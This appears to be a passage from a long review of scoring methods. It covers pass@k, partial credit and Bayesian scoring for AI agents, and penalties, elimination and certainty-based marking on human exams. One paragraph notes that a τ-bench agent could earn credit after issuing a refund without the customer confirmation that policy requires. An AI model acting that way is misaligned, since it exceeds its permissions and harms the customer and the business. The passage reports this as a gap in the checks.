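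Weights change the partial-credit score only when some requirements are harder than others. If an agent meets every requirement 90% of the time, it averages 90% under any weights. But if nine requirements are formalities that it always meets, and the tenth is the actual problem, which it solves 10% of the time, it averages 91% under equal weights and 55% when the tenth carries half the marks. Its full-completion rate is 10% under either set of weights, and that rate can never exceed the success rate on the hardest requirement.

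A floor score above zero gives an agent points for work it didn't do. On a software task, the requirements often include leaving existing features intact, and an agent can meet those by doing nothing. If four of the ten requirements hold before the agent starts, the floor score is 40%. An agent that preserves those four and independently meets each of the other six half the time averages 70% but completes 1.6% of the tasks. Rescaling so that the floor counts as zero lowers the 70% to 50%. This leaves most of the gap between the average score and the completion rate, because completing a task requires meeting all six remaining requirements.

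The best argument for partial credit is that it can distinguish weak systems from one another. Suppose each task has ten independent requirements, and one agent meets each requirement 50% of the time while another does so 70% of the time. They would fully complete 0.1% and 2.8% of tasks. On 100 tasks they would probably finish none and about three, too few to be sure which is better, but their partial-credit averages would be far apart. Chen and colleagues discuss a similar case, the programming benchmark APPS, whose creators also reported the share of tests passed by incorrect programs because so few programs were fully correct. Chen and colleagues chose not to use that measure. Partial credit is a sensible way to track progress on tasks that are still too hard, as long as nobody reads the average as a completion rate.

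Strict scoring can also miss errors, because a full-completion rate covers only the requirements that the evaluator checks. In *τ-bench*, an agent earns its point only if the database ends up exactly as it should and the agent's messages contain all the required information. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could still earn the point after issuing a refund without the explicit customer confirmation that the shop's policy requires.

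The effects of allowing repeated attempts and giving partial credit compound. An agent that meets each of ten requirements 90% of the time, and so completes 35% of tasks, has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) and a 4% chance of succeeding in all three (pass^3).

### Replacing pass@k with an estimate and an interval

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, object to pass@k on statistical grounds. They argue that it gives unstable rankings when attempts are few, especially when k is close to n, and that its uncertainty is hard to estimate. They propose estimating each question's success probability by Bayesian inference. The evaluator starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what is plausible before any attempts, and updates it with the results to get a posterior. With a prior that treats all probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally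 likely, c right answers in n attempts give a posterior mean of

(c + 1) / (n + 2)

and a variance of μ(1 − μ)/(n + 3), where μ is that mean. Three right answers out of ten give 4/12, or 33%. If a model has that record on each of 30 questions, its overall score is 33% with a 95% interval of roughly 29% to 38%. The method also handles partial credit, since an evaluator can sort answers into several categories and give each a weight. Hariri and colleagues advise against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap.

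One study tested ranking methods on four mathematics competitions with 30 problems each, running every model 80 times per problem. On one competition, the ranking of 11 models by posterior mean took 27 attempts per problem on average to settle into its final order, while the ranking by the best version of pass@k took 49. On another competition, the two methods took 44 and 70 attempts.

This comparison favours the new method by design. The "final order" is the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 attempts, which is pass@1. Hariri and colleagues prove that, with the uniform prior and equal numbers of attempts per model, their method ranks models exactly as average accuracy does. So the experiment shows that an early pass@1 ranking predicts the final pass@1 ranking better than an early pass@8 ranking does. This is useful to know, but it is little evidence of how well pass@8 measures what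 it is meant to measure. In their simulations all the metrics eventually agreed on the ranking, but this need not happen in general, as the model that always solves 60% of tasks and the erratic one show.

The uniform prior also inflates the scores of weak models. A model that makes one attempt at each of 30 questions and gets them all wrong has a posterior mean of 1/3 on each, so its overall score is 33%. With ten wrong attempts per question, the score is still 8%. The ranking is unaffected, but anyone who reads the score as a measure of capability would be misled. Hariri and colleagues give a simple conversion that avoids this by attaching the uncertainty to the ordinary average instead of the posterior mean.

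The case for repeated attempts is strongest when models differ only slightly. In one simulation, two models had true accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. Even with 80 attempts per question, the better model scored higher only 84% of the time, and reaching 95% took about 200 attempts. A leaderboard that runs each question once cannot reliably rank such a pair.

Pass@k can have an interval too, so the wish for one is not a reason to abandon it. Hariri and colleagues wrote that its variance had no exact formula, but Milletarì and Kundu have since derived one for both pass@k and pass^k. They also show that an interval can leave out the larger source of uncertainty. In a simulated test of 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, the standard error was 2.0 points from the randomness of the attempts alone, and 7.3 points after allowing for the chance that another 20 tasks would have been harder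 or easier. The intervals of Hariri and colleagues cover only the randomness of the attempts, so they suit claims about a particular set of questions but are too narrow for claims about mathematics in general.

### Pass@k as a training target

Developers can also train a model to raise its pass@k. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a checker marks the answers, and the training algorithm makes successful answers more likely. Yu (2025) argues in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR* that pass@k is useful for diagnosing a model but is a poor training objective. A low pass@1 with a high pass@k indicates that the model can produce correct answers but rarely does, so training has correct answers to reinforce. Milletarì and Kundu add that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model will achieve after training. The diagnosis fails on multiple-choice questions, because blind guessing produces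 the same pattern.

Yu's objection to the training objective follows from the slope of the pass@k curve. A small rise in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k − 1) times as much. For any one question, training on pass@k therefore pushes the model in the same direction as training on pass@1, but with a different strength. When k = 10 and p is 50%, the multiplier is about 0.02, so training barely pushes the model even though it still fails half the time. When p is close to zero, the multiplier is nearly 10, but the algorithm seldom has a right answer to reinforce. At p = 0.1%, ten attempts include one only 1% of the time.

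Rare successes make training on pass@k difficult, but training on pass@1 also has nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails. The change in strength matters because a model trains on many questions at once. With k = 10, a question the model solves 5% of the time gets over 300 times the multiplier of one it solves half the time. That shifts training towards hard questions, which is roughly what Walder and Karkhanis want when they optimize pass@k directly. Yu replies that a high pass@k results from good exploration and that developers should encourage exploration itself.

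The objection that training on pass@10 neglects half-learned tasks is harder to answer. Raising a model's success rate on a task from 50% to 90% adds less than 0.1 percentage points to its pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so training on it gives almost no credit for the improvement. The same change raises pass^10, the chance that all ten succeed, from 0.1% to 35%.

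## Experiments on human examinees: penalties for wrong answers

Educators have argued over penalties for wrong answers for nearly as long as schools have used multiple-choice tests. American schools adopted these tests in the 1910s because they were quicker than essays, and critics soon complained that pupils could score points by guessing. According to Frary, many educators thought points won by guessing were ill-gotten, and that multiple-choice scores were too high because pupils did worse on comparable fill-in-the-blank tests. The first corrections for guessing were McCall's right-minus-wrong rule of 1920 and Holzinger's general formula of 1924.

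Some examiners went beyond a penalty that cancels out blind guessing. Kanzow and colleagues list rules for two-option questions that took off two points for an error (Gates, 1921) or three (Wood, 1923). In 1930 Staffelbach took off one point for an error and gave 0.7 of a point for a blank, so a pupil who left every question blank would have scored 70%.

The instructions to examinees caused as much trouble as the scoring formula. For years examiners told people not to guess if they were unsure. The psychometrician Frederick Davis objected in 1967 that examinees who ignored this advice were likely to score higher than equally able ones who followed it, because those who guessed could often rule out an option or two first. On most formula-scored tests, examiners now tell people to guess whenever they can eliminate an option.

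### Lord's assumption

Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service made the best theoretical case for penalties. In *Formula Scoring and Validity*, Lord (1962) calculated how much random guessing weakens a test's validity, meaning how well the scores reflect what the test is supposed to measure. The loss in validity from abandoning formula scoring was usually small when expressed as a correlation, but it could look larger when expressed in terms of test length, because a formula-scored test might need fewer questions to reach the same validity.

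In *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, Lord (1974) rejected the know-or-guess premise behind the original formula as "usually totally implausible". His new argument assumes that, under formula scoring, people leave blank only the questions on which they would otherwise have guessed completely at random, as the thesis *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring* explains. If that is true, formula scores estimate ability better than number-right scores and have higher test reliability, meaning that they would rank the same people more consistently if those people took the test again.

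For example, someone who knows 40 of 100 answers and leaves the rest blank gets a formula score of exactly 40. If they instead guess blindly among four options on the other 60, their score still averages 40, but luck typically moves it up or down by 4 or 5 points. On a true-false test, luck moves it by nearly 8 points, because the difference between a lucky and an unlucky guess is 2 points instead of 1⅓.

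The dispute therefore depended on how people would have done on the questions they left blank, which an experimenter can check. Cross and Frary did so in 1977 by having the same people work under both sets of instructions. People got more of their former blanks right than chance would predict, and the size of their gain was related to their personalities. Rowley and Traub reported in the same year that even people who believed they knew nothing about a question could beat chance on it. Angoff and Schrader (1984) used large samples and found no such effect, but Albanese reanalysed their data two years later and found above-chance success in one phase of the study.

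Frary, who took part in this argument, concluded that the benefits and harms of formula scoring were generally minimal. He would consider it only for tests on which many people can't rule out any option on many of the questions. These include tests with tight time limits, where people would otherwise answer the unread questions at random, and very hard tests with low pass marks.

Budescu and Bar-Hillel objected in 1993 that test scores with penalties reflect willingness to gamble as well as knowledge. Someone who knows 40 answers and can narrow the other 60 questions down to two options will average 60 under formula scoring if they answer every question. An equally knowledgeable person who answers only when certain will score 40, which is 20 points lower purely because of temperament.

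*The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades* (Leite-Mendes, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) recounts a 1954 study in which Sherriffs and Boomer gave students a personality test. Introverted, anxious students with low self-esteem left more questions blank, including some they knew the answers to, and formula scoring put them at a disadvantage against students who knew the course equally well.

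### Trials in medical schools

Much of the recent evidence comes from the Netherlands, where medical schools used formula scoring for their progress tests. Students in every year of the course sit the same test, which is set at the level of a graduating student. First-year students can't answer most of it, so the test traditionally offered a "don't know" option worth zero points and penalized wrong answers.

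In 1999 Muijtjens and colleagues found that students who rarely guessed got lower scores under formula scoring, but that the scores were more reliable. *The don't know option in progress testing* (Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues, 2015) reports that one later group of researchers cited the study when recommending against penalties in progress tests, and another cited it when recommending them.

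Ravesloot and colleagues ran a trial during a real examination for radiology residents. They split 200 true-false questions into two matched halves and randomly assigned 337 residents to two groups. Each group took one half with a "don't know" option and a one-point penalty for errors, then the other half under number-right scoring. Reliability averaged 0.74 with the penalty and 0.62 without it, where 1 is perfect. The penalty version was more reliable in nine of ten comparisons. In those nine, the 100-question number-right test would have needed between 33 and 230 more questions to be equally reliable.

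The penalty also introduced bias. Among residents with the same training and the same number-right score, a man who chose "don't know" on an extra 10% of the questions got a formula score about 4 points lower, and a woman about 2.5 points lower. Once the researchers had allowed for training, number-right scores explained 27% of the variation in formula scores, and use of the "don't know" option explained another 8%. The more knowledgeable residents lost more by using the option, presumably because their hunches were better. Women used it slightly more often than men but more wisely, so neither sex had an overall advantage.

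The 8% may overstate the bias. The number-right score has a reliability of only 0.62, so it is a rough measure of knowledge, and some of what looks like caution could be ignorance that it did not detect. The residents always took the penalty half first, so tiredness could account for part of the difference in reliability.

A second crossover trial got the opposite result on reliability. In *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training*, Cecilio-Fernandes, Medema and colleagues (2017) gave 298 students from four Dutch schools two tests of 100 old progress-test questions. Half the students took the first test with a penalty and the second without one, and the rest did the reverse. The researchers analysed the answers with a Rasch model, in which the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between the student's ability and the question's difficulty.

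| | Ravesloot and colleagues | Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Examinees | 337 radiology residents | 298 medical students |
| Questions | True-false | Two to five options |
| Reliability with a penalty | 0.74 on average | 0.73 and 0.77 |
| Reliability without a penalty | 0.62 on average | 0.80 and 0.82 |

Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues also found three times as many malfunctioning questions under formula scoring, 36 compared with 12. On 25 of the 36, the students who lost points for a wrong answer were on average more able than those who answered correctly or those who chose "don't know".

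The researchers removed the malfunctioning questions before calculating reliability. If each test lost only its own bad questions, the penalty versions had 84 and 80 questions left, while the number-right versions still had 94. Shorter tests are less reliable, so length would explain part of the difference. The standard adjustment for length would shrink the differences in reliability from 0.07 and 0.05 to about 0.05 and 0.02, which would still favour number-right scoring, but not by much.

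Differences between the two trials could explain why they disagree. The radiologists answered true-false questions, on which guessing adds the most noise. Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues also left out questions that no more than a quarter of students could answer, so their students had less need to guess blindly. Formula scores can also be more reliable without being a better measure of knowledge, because a person's boldness affects their answers throughout a test. Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues raise this possibility about the earlier findings in favour of penalties.

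### What the blanks were hiding

The largest study of the question, *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* (van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues, 2025), compared the results of 5,914 students who had taken both the old and new versions of the Dutch progress test. The old version had 200 questions, a penalty for wrong answers and a question-mark option for "don't know". In the new version, introduced in 2022, a computer picks each question based on the student's answers so far, and students have to answer every one.

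Among students with the same score on the old test, those who had left more blanks tended to do better on the new one. In the first year of medical school, leaving one standard deviation more blanks went with scoring 0.47 standard deviations higher on the new test. The figure fell with each year of study, to 0.22 in the fifth.

This in effect tests Lord's assumption again, on thousands of students. If students had left blank only the questions they would have guessed at random, the number of blanks should not have added to what the old score predicted. It did, so many of the cautious students probably knew more than their old scores showed.

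The pattern was less clear when van Wijk and colleagues sorted students into clusters with similar results. In most of the fifth-year clusters, more blanks went with lower scores on the new test. But one cluster of 236 fifth-year students had left few blanks and scored above average on the old test, then scored slightly below average on the new one. The researchers suggest that these students had learned to take advantage of the old scoring rule, but they had no data on what the students were thinking. The two tests also differed in other ways. For example, students could move back and forth through the old test but not the new one.

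Attempts to measure temperament directly have been less conclusive. Leite-Mendes and colleagues gave medical students in Porto questionnaires about their attitudes to risk and ambiguity. They compared the responses with the students' results on two exams, each with 100 true-false questions under formula scoring. On average, the students had left more than a third of the questions blank. Their attitude to risk didn't predict how many they left blank or how many they got right.

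The main link was with a dislike of ambiguity in medicine, such as uncertainty about whether a screening test works. In the immunology examination, students with a moderate dislike left fewer blanks and got more answers right than students at either extreme. The microbiology examination didn't show the same pattern. One curved relationship is weak evidence of any real effect, because the study had three questionnaires, two examinations and three outcomes to compare.

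Leite-Mendes and colleagues still advise against formula scoring, and their best argument doesn't depend on their own data. Good and bad luck tend to cancel out over the many examinations a medical student sits, but a scoring rule that puts cautious students at a disadvantage does so in every examination.

### Penalties when behaviour doesn't change

Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, used simulations to isolate the effect of a penalty when it doesn't change how people answer. Every simulated examinee answered every question, and each question had five options. The researchers wanted to pass people who knew at least half the material, so they set each pass mark at the average score of someone who knew exactly half: 60% under number-right scoring, 50% under formula scoring, and 20% under a harsher rule that subtracts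 a full point for each error.

All three rules then passed and failed exactly the same people, as they must when nobody leaves a blank. But if a school uses a 60% pass mark under every rule, the knowledge someone needs for an expected score of 60% rises from 50% under number-right scoring to 60% under formula scoring and 75% under the harsher rule. This may help explain why fewer students passed under formula scoring in an anatomy study that Leite-Mendes and colleagues describe, although the two main rules were equally reliable.

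Lengthening the test improved accuracy, though less than one might hope. When examinees' levels of knowledge were evenly spread, 24 questions were enough to classify 90% of them correctly, and 94 to classify 95%. When more examinees were close to the borderline, it took 71 questions to reach 90% and about 300 to approach 95%. Someone who knew 45% of the material still had a 9% chance of passing a 300-question test.

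Pink and colleagues note that real examinees may react to a penalty. But their result implies that, if the pass mark is adjusted properly, a penalty can make pass-or-fail decisions better or worse only by changing which questions people answer or how they answer them.

### Who leaves questions blank

Penalties change which questions people answer, and they affect some people more than others. *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* reports a laboratory experiment in which people took a test of practice questions for an American history examination. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty, but when wrong answers were penalised, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, although they knew as much and were just as confident. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. People who skipped questions scored significantly worse than others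 with the same knowledge.

Rewarding blanks can have a similar effect. Iriberri and Rey-Biel, in *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls*, analysed about 10,000 mathematics tests on which a blank earned a point in one half of the test and nothing in the other. Female participants left more blanks than male participants in both halves, and the difference was larger in the half that rewarded blanks.

Chile provided a natural experiment when it removed the penalty for wrong answers from its national university entrance exam. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, found that women had skipped many more questions than men under the old rule, and that this difference shrank after the change. The gender gap in scores also narrowed, mainly among high performers and in mathematics, social science and chemistry.

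The Chilean result is stronger evidence than a laboratory study in one respect, because the candidates were competing for university places. But it compares results before and after the penalty was removed, so it could also reflect other changes. The Chilean Council of Rectors' *PSU Essays with curricular adjustments* covers the removal of the penalty on the same page as sample papers revised for a new curriculum. Still, removing the penalty is an obvious reason for women in particular to skip fewer questions, and it is hard to see why a new curriculum would have that effect.

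Women do not lose out in every examination that penalizes wrong answers. In *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, researchers randomly varied which questions carried a penalty on a microeconomics final taken by more than 500 students at a Spanish university. Women outscored men on both parts of the examination, and by more on the part with penalties. Risk aversion affected how students answered but not their overall scores.

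*Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests* found that, in Turkey, women skipped significantly more questions than men among applicants in the quantitative track, but not in the other tracks. Within that track the gap was larger in mathematics and on harder questions, and it reversed in literature. A general aversion to risk would not reverse from one subject to another, so confidence in the subject probably plays a part.

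The effect of a penalty also depends on how well the cautious examinees score. In Chile, removing the penalty narrowed score gaps mostly among high performers. Conde-Ruiz, Ganuza and García (2020) studied the exam that Spanish doctors take to enter specialist training, and concluded that the women who skipped questions were probably not the top scorers. A penalty could therefore change who wins the most competitive places in Chile but have little effect on those places in Spain.

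### What examination boards decided

Until 2016, the SAT, the American university admissions test, took off a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, the standard formula-scoring penalty for questions with five options. The College Board, which owns the test, said that number-right scoring, which replaced it, was simpler and would encourage students to give their best answer to every question. Leite-Mendes and colleagues call this change the most notable of several recent decisions to abandon formula scoring.

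The Dutch medical schools dropped their question-mark option mainly because they wanted a more efficient and reliable test, and the adaptive version did not need the option. In some countries, the law may prevent examiners from penalizing wrong answers. Kanzow and colleagues warn, for instance, that rules with negative marks may not be legally acceptable in Germany.

Several large entrance examinations still penalize wrong answers. Turkey's university entrance examination has long used the rule the SAT gave up, which deducts a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question. India's national entrance tests for medicine and engineering give four marks for a right answer and deduct one for a wrong answer. On a four-option question, this penalty is slightly smaller than under formula scoring, so a blind guess gains a little on average.

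VoxEU's *precision versus bias multiple choice exams*, an article about research on the Turkish examination, presents the choice of whether to penalise wrong answers as a trade-off between precision and fairness. Admissions officers who have to separate thousands of candidates with nearly equal scores have more reason than a classroom teacher to worry about both lucky guesses and a rule that favours bolder candidates, since a few points can decide who gets a place.

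### Noise, bias and honesty about ignorance

A penalty reduces noise only if it stops people from guessing blindly. Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues cite a finding that formula scoring may cut random guessing to as little as 2% of the questions. The benefit should be greatest where people would otherwise guess a lot. Ravesloot and colleagues report that first-year students answered only about 20% of the questions on one medical school's progress test. An ordinary course examination has much less noise to remove, because most students know most of the answers.

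The evidence for bias is stronger on the whole, although the studies disagree about how large it is and whom it affects. Bias is also harder to fix than noise, because a longer test can reduce noise but doesn't help a student who is too cautious on every question. Better instructions might help. In a 1976 study that Leite-Mendes and colleagues describe, students left more questions blank when examiners stressed that the penalty was severe. Number-right scoring therefore looks like the better default for a test meant only to measure knowledge, unless the test would force most people to guess on a large share of the questions.

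Many medical teachers like penalties for a different reason. They want future doctors to recognize when they don't know something, and number-right scoring rewards students for hiding it. Penalties lead students to leave questions blank, but there is little evidence that they make students better judges of their own knowledge. An earlier Dutch study of progress tests, discussed by van Wijk and colleagues, found that students' judgements of what they knew became less accurate as they advanced through medical school. Opponents of penalties add that doctors often have to act on partial knowledge, which penalties discourage students from using.

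Ravesloot and colleagues point out that differences in how students use the "don't know" option bias scores only if the test is meant to measure knowledge alone. If the test is also meant to measure whether students recognize the limits of their knowledge, the 8% of the variation in scores that comes from these differences could be useful information rather than error.

Number-right scoring also treats bold and cautious people equally only if they all answer every question. The people in the laboratory experiment did so when there was no penalty, but language models don't necessarily. GPT-5-mini left many SimpleQA questions blank, which lowered its accuracy under number-right scoring, even though human examiners recommend this rule partly because it protects cautious people.

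## Experiments on human examinees: partial credit and second attempts

Someone who can rule out two of a question's four options knows more than someone who can rule out none, but if both pick a wrong answer they get the same mark. Penalizing wrong answers doesn't help, since every wrong answer loses the same amount. Psychometricians have therefore tried to measure partial knowledge directly, usually by asking examinees for more than a single choice.

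### One question under different rules

Suppose a question has four options, A to D. An examinee is sure that C and D are wrong, and thinks A is 70% likely to be right and B 30%. If these judgements are well calibrated, picking A earns 0.70 points on average under number-right scoring and 0.60 under formula scoring.

Under elimination scoring, which Coombs, Milholland and Womer studied in 1956, examinees cross out every option they believe is wrong. With four options, each wrong option crossed out earns a third of a point, and crossing out the right answer loses a whole point. If an examinee knows that C and D are wrong and gives A a 70% chance of being right and B a 30% chance, crossing out C and D earns two thirds of a point for certain. Crossing out B as well would bring the total to one point if A is right and minus a third of a point if B is right, for an average of 0.60, so the examinee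 should stop at two. In general, crossing out an option raises the expected score only if that option has less than a 25% chance of being right.

In probability scoring, which the mathematician Bruno de Finetti advocated in 1965, examinees give a probability for every option. Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys (1978), in *Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice Items*, used a rule that gives 1 + log₁₀(p) points, where p is the probability on the right answer. The rule has a cut-off for very small values of p, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An examinee who believes A has a 70% chance of being right and B a 30% chance, and reports those probabilities, gets 0.85 if A is right and 0.48 if B is right, for an expected score of 0.73. This is a proper scoring rule, so exaggerating their confidence in A would lower the expected score.

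In certainty-based marking, the examinee picks an answer and then states one of three levels of certainty. Gardner-Medwin's *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science* describes the scheme, which is used at University College London. Moodle, a popular teaching platform, gives the same marks in its guide, *Using certainty-based marking*.

| Certainty level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Best level when the chance of being right is |
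|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | below 67% |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 67% to 80% |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | above 80% |

An examinee with a 70% chance of being right would average 0.70 marks at level 1, 0.80 at level 2 and 0.30 at level 3. Level 2 is the best choice, but 0.80 is only 27% of the maximum of 3 marks.

Answer-until-correct scoring lets examinees keep choosing until they find the right answer, with less credit for each later attempt. If the four attempts are worth 100%, 50%, 25% and 0% of the credit, the examinee will pick A, then B if necessary, and earn 85% on average.

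| Scoring method | What the examinee does | Average mark, as a share of the maximum | Average mark with no knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-based marking | Picks A at level 2 | 27% | 8% |
| Formula scoring | Picks A | 60% | 0% |
| Elimination scoring | Crosses out C and D | 67% | 0% |
| Number-right scoring | Picks A | 70% | 25% |
| Probability scoring | States 70% and 30% | 73% | 40% |
| Answer-until-correct | Picks A, then B if needed | 85% | 44% |
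| Full credit for either of two tries | Picks A, then B if needed | 100% | 50% |

The same state of knowledge can earn anything from 27% to 100%, depending on the scoring rule. Frary (1980), in *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing*, compared six scoring methods and also found that scores for partial knowledge differed substantially between them. Under all six, someone with a false belief could expect to score lower than someone who knew nothing.

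### Crossing out wrong options

Elimination scoring with its traditional marks makes it easier to score well on a test. In *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias*, Bond and colleagues (2013) had life-science students answer identically worded questions in two ways: choosing one option, with a penalty for wrong answers, and crossing out options. Crossing out options raised the average score by 4.3 points among first-year students and 3.4 among second-years, or about a tenth of their scores under the first method.

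The scoring rule itself explains much of the rise. On a five-option question, a student who is evenly torn between two options gets three quarters of a point for crossing out the other three. Under formula scoring, the same student would average three eighths of a point by picking one of the two.

Arnold and Arnold devised a stricter set of marks that removes this bonus. If there are n options and the examinee crosses out x of them without losing the right answer, the mark is

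x / ((n − x)(n − 1))

Crossing out the right answer loses 1/(n − 1) of a point, the usual formula-scoring penalty. On the four-option question, crossing out C and D now earns 2/(2 × 3), or a third of a point, which is the same as the average score from guessing at random between A and B.

*Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* (Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of these stricter marks on 683 medical students in Leuven, in the final examinations of two courses. In paediatrics, one year group used elimination and the other used formula scoring, and in gynaecology they swapped. Average scores did not differ significantly between the two methods after adjustment for the students' grades, sex and examination date.

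Nearly all the students showed doubt at least once, and on average they did so on 15% to 19% of the questions. They also left about five fewer questions blank in every hundred. In gynaecology, women had left more blanks than men under formula scoring, and elimination greatly reduced the difference. Paediatrics had no such difference to begin with.

The evidence that elimination reduced guessing is weaker. Students under elimination scoring committed to a single answer on about 11% fewer of the questions than those under formula scoring, who could express doubt only by leaving a question blank. Some of the students under formula scoring would have chosen something between a single answer and a blank if they could, whether or not their single answers were guesses.

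The stricter marks also don't make admitting doubt the best strategy. It scores as well as guessing, on average, only when the remaining options are equally plausible. The examinee who leans 70–30 towards A earns a third of a point for admitting doubt but averages 0.60 for choosing A. The rule does offer a safe choice to people who dislike gambling, which could explain why the number of blanks fell.

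Some students and teachers objected that a medical student could earn marks without ruling out a dangerous option. Vanderoost and colleagues reply that the mark for partial knowledge is always below half, so nobody can pass on partial knowledge alone.

### Stating confidence

Certainty-based marking works only if students can judge their own answers, and in an early trial they could. Gardner-Medwin analysed 107 sessions in which medical students practised on true-false physiology questions. They were right 56% of the time at certainty level 1, 71% at level 2 and 83% at level 3. Each figure falls within the range where that level is the best choice. The students had volunteered to use the system, so they may have been more careful than most.

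*Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) compared certainty-based marking with number-right scoring on 17 medical examinations, each taken by more than 300 students. Test reliability was 0.92 with certainty-based marking and 0.89 without. As with formula scoring, higher reliability could just mean that bold students are consistently bold, so a further check is more informative. Gardner-Medwin split each examination into odd and even questions and used the scores on one half to predict the number of right answers on the other. Certainty-based scores predicted this number slightly better than number-right scores did (correlations of 0.829 and 0.814). Among the bottom third of each class, where pass-or-fail decisions are made, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.43.

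So the certainty levels added some information about knowledge, but not much. The analysis also began by adding an average of 1.2% to the marks of students who had misjudged their certainty. This hides some of the harm that poor judgement could do.

Students disliked how low the scores looked. *Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores* (Gardner-Medwin, 2013) reports that someone who gets 80% of the answers right typically receives only about 50% of the maximum mark. A student with an 80% chance of being right on every question would average 40%, while one who was certain of 60% of true-false answers and guessed the rest would also get 80% right but average 67%. The score therefore distinguishes between students with the same accuracy, but people still compare it with the percentage of right answers.

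Gardner-Medwin's solution was to report accuracy plus a small bonus or deduction for how well students had separated their reliable answers from their doubtful ones. This adjustment was a tenth of the difference between a student's average certainty-based mark and the average they would have earned by choosing the same certainty level for every answer. In examinations the bonus was typically 2% to 5%, and it improved reliability as much as adding 57% more questions would have.

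Probability scoring is more precise in theory but harder to use. In their main experiment, Poizner and colleagues gave 507 psychology students eight questions on obscure subjects such as the design of Kentucky rifles. To control what each student knew, they provided fact sheets with enough information to rule out one to four of the five options. A third of the students picked one answer, a third ranked the options and a third assigned probabilities.

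If everyone had used the probabilities perfectly, students with the same fact sheet would have got the same score, and reliability would have been 1. In practice, ranking reached 0.66, and probability scoring was about as reliable only after the researchers dropped two students who had misunderstood the method or hadn't cooperated. Both methods were still more reliable than right-or-wrong marking, which would have needed 52% more questions to match ranking and 63% more to match probability scoring.

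### Second attempts

Answer-until-correct scoring is the closest human counterpart of pass@k, and *The Impact of the Immediate Feedback Assessment Technique on Course Evaluations* (Maurer and Kropp, 2015) suggests how much retries can add. In two semesters of an American university course, students took four-option examinations on ordinary answer sheets and averaged 72.4%. In the next two semesters, students took the same examinations on scratch cards, which reveal a star under the right answer. They averaged 71.8% on their first choices, so they knew no more than the earlier students. Half credit for a correct second choice and a quarter for a correct third raised their average to 82.2%.

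Under a rule with no discount, every student who kept scratching until they found the right answer would have scored 100%. In earlier studies, a harsher discount, with 25% credit for a second choice and 10% for a third, had added only 5 or 6 points. In the semesters with generous retry credit, students also expected better grades and rated the instructor more highly. This comparison is between different students in different semesters, but it suggests that lenient marking can also benefit the marker.

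Retry credit can still measure real knowledge. Slepkov (2013), in *Integrated Testlets and the Immediate Feedback Assessment Technique*, looked at a physics final taken by 49 students, in which a correct second choice earned 30% credit. This raised the average from 62% to 67%. The top fifteen students earned 65% of the retry credit available to them, while the bottom fifteen earned 39%, not much better than the 33% expected from blind guessing. The strong students apparently had partial knowledge of the questions they first got wrong.

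Maurer and Kropp's students earned 75% of their available retry credit, but blind guessing after a first mistake would have earned 50%, because the scheme also gave credit for third choices.

The studies conflict on whether retries make a test more reliable. Slepkov and Godfrey (2019), in *Partial Credit in Answer-Until-Correct Multiple-Choice Tests Deployed in a Classroom Setting*, found that retries improved reliability across 26 university examinations. *The Answer-Until-Correct Item Format Revisited*, a study of about 2,000 Spanish students, found no significant improvement in reliability or validity by the traditional measures. In a more detailed statistical model, however, retries did give extra information about students with low scores, presumably because those students get more questions wrong at first and so make more second choices.

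How much extra attempts raise a score depends greatly on how much credit is deducted for each one. The calculus course in *Computer-based and paper-and-pencil tests* (2020) allowed six attempts at each problem, worth 100%, 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%. Suppose a student has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, independently of the others. The student's pass@6 would be 74%, and the average score under this scheme would be 60%, three times the student's pass@1. Giving 100%, 50% and 25% for the first three attempts and no credit after that would lower the average to 31%.

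Teachers choose these discounts partly to keep students trying. *A comparison of integrated testlet and constructed-response question formats* (2014) explains that its scheme gave 10% credit for a third choice to keep more students engaged without raising the overall score much. There is no obvious reason to encourage a language model this way.

Scratch cards also differ from pass@k because they give feedback. A student who sees that the first choice was wrong won't choose it again, whereas a model making separate attempts usually starts afresh each time. If a model picked A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and A was right, its pass@2 would be 91%, because it would pick B twice 9% of the time. A student with the same preferences would always find A within two choices.

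### Steps within a longer problem

On written problems, examiners usually give partial credit for completed steps. Simply adding up the points treats every half-finished answer as equal, although half of a hard problem may take more ability than the whole of an easy one. The partial credit model, which the psychometrician Geoff Masters published in 1982, deals with this by giving each step its own difficulty. It extends the Rasch model from right-or-wrong questions to questions with several possible marks. If θ is a person's ability and δₓ is the difficulty of step x, then

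log(P(x) / P(x − 1)) = θ − δₓ

Here P(x) is the probability of completing exactly x steps, and the logarithm is natural. The steps have a fixed order, although a later step may be easier than an earlier one.

Suppose a problem has two steps, setting up an equation (difficulty −1) and solving it (difficulty 1). A person with ability 0 has a 21% chance of scoring nothing, a 58% chance of one point and a 21% chance of two. At ability 1, those chances become 6%, 47% and 47%. An ability of 0 best explains a score of one out of two. If both steps were two units harder, an ability of 2 would best explain the same score.

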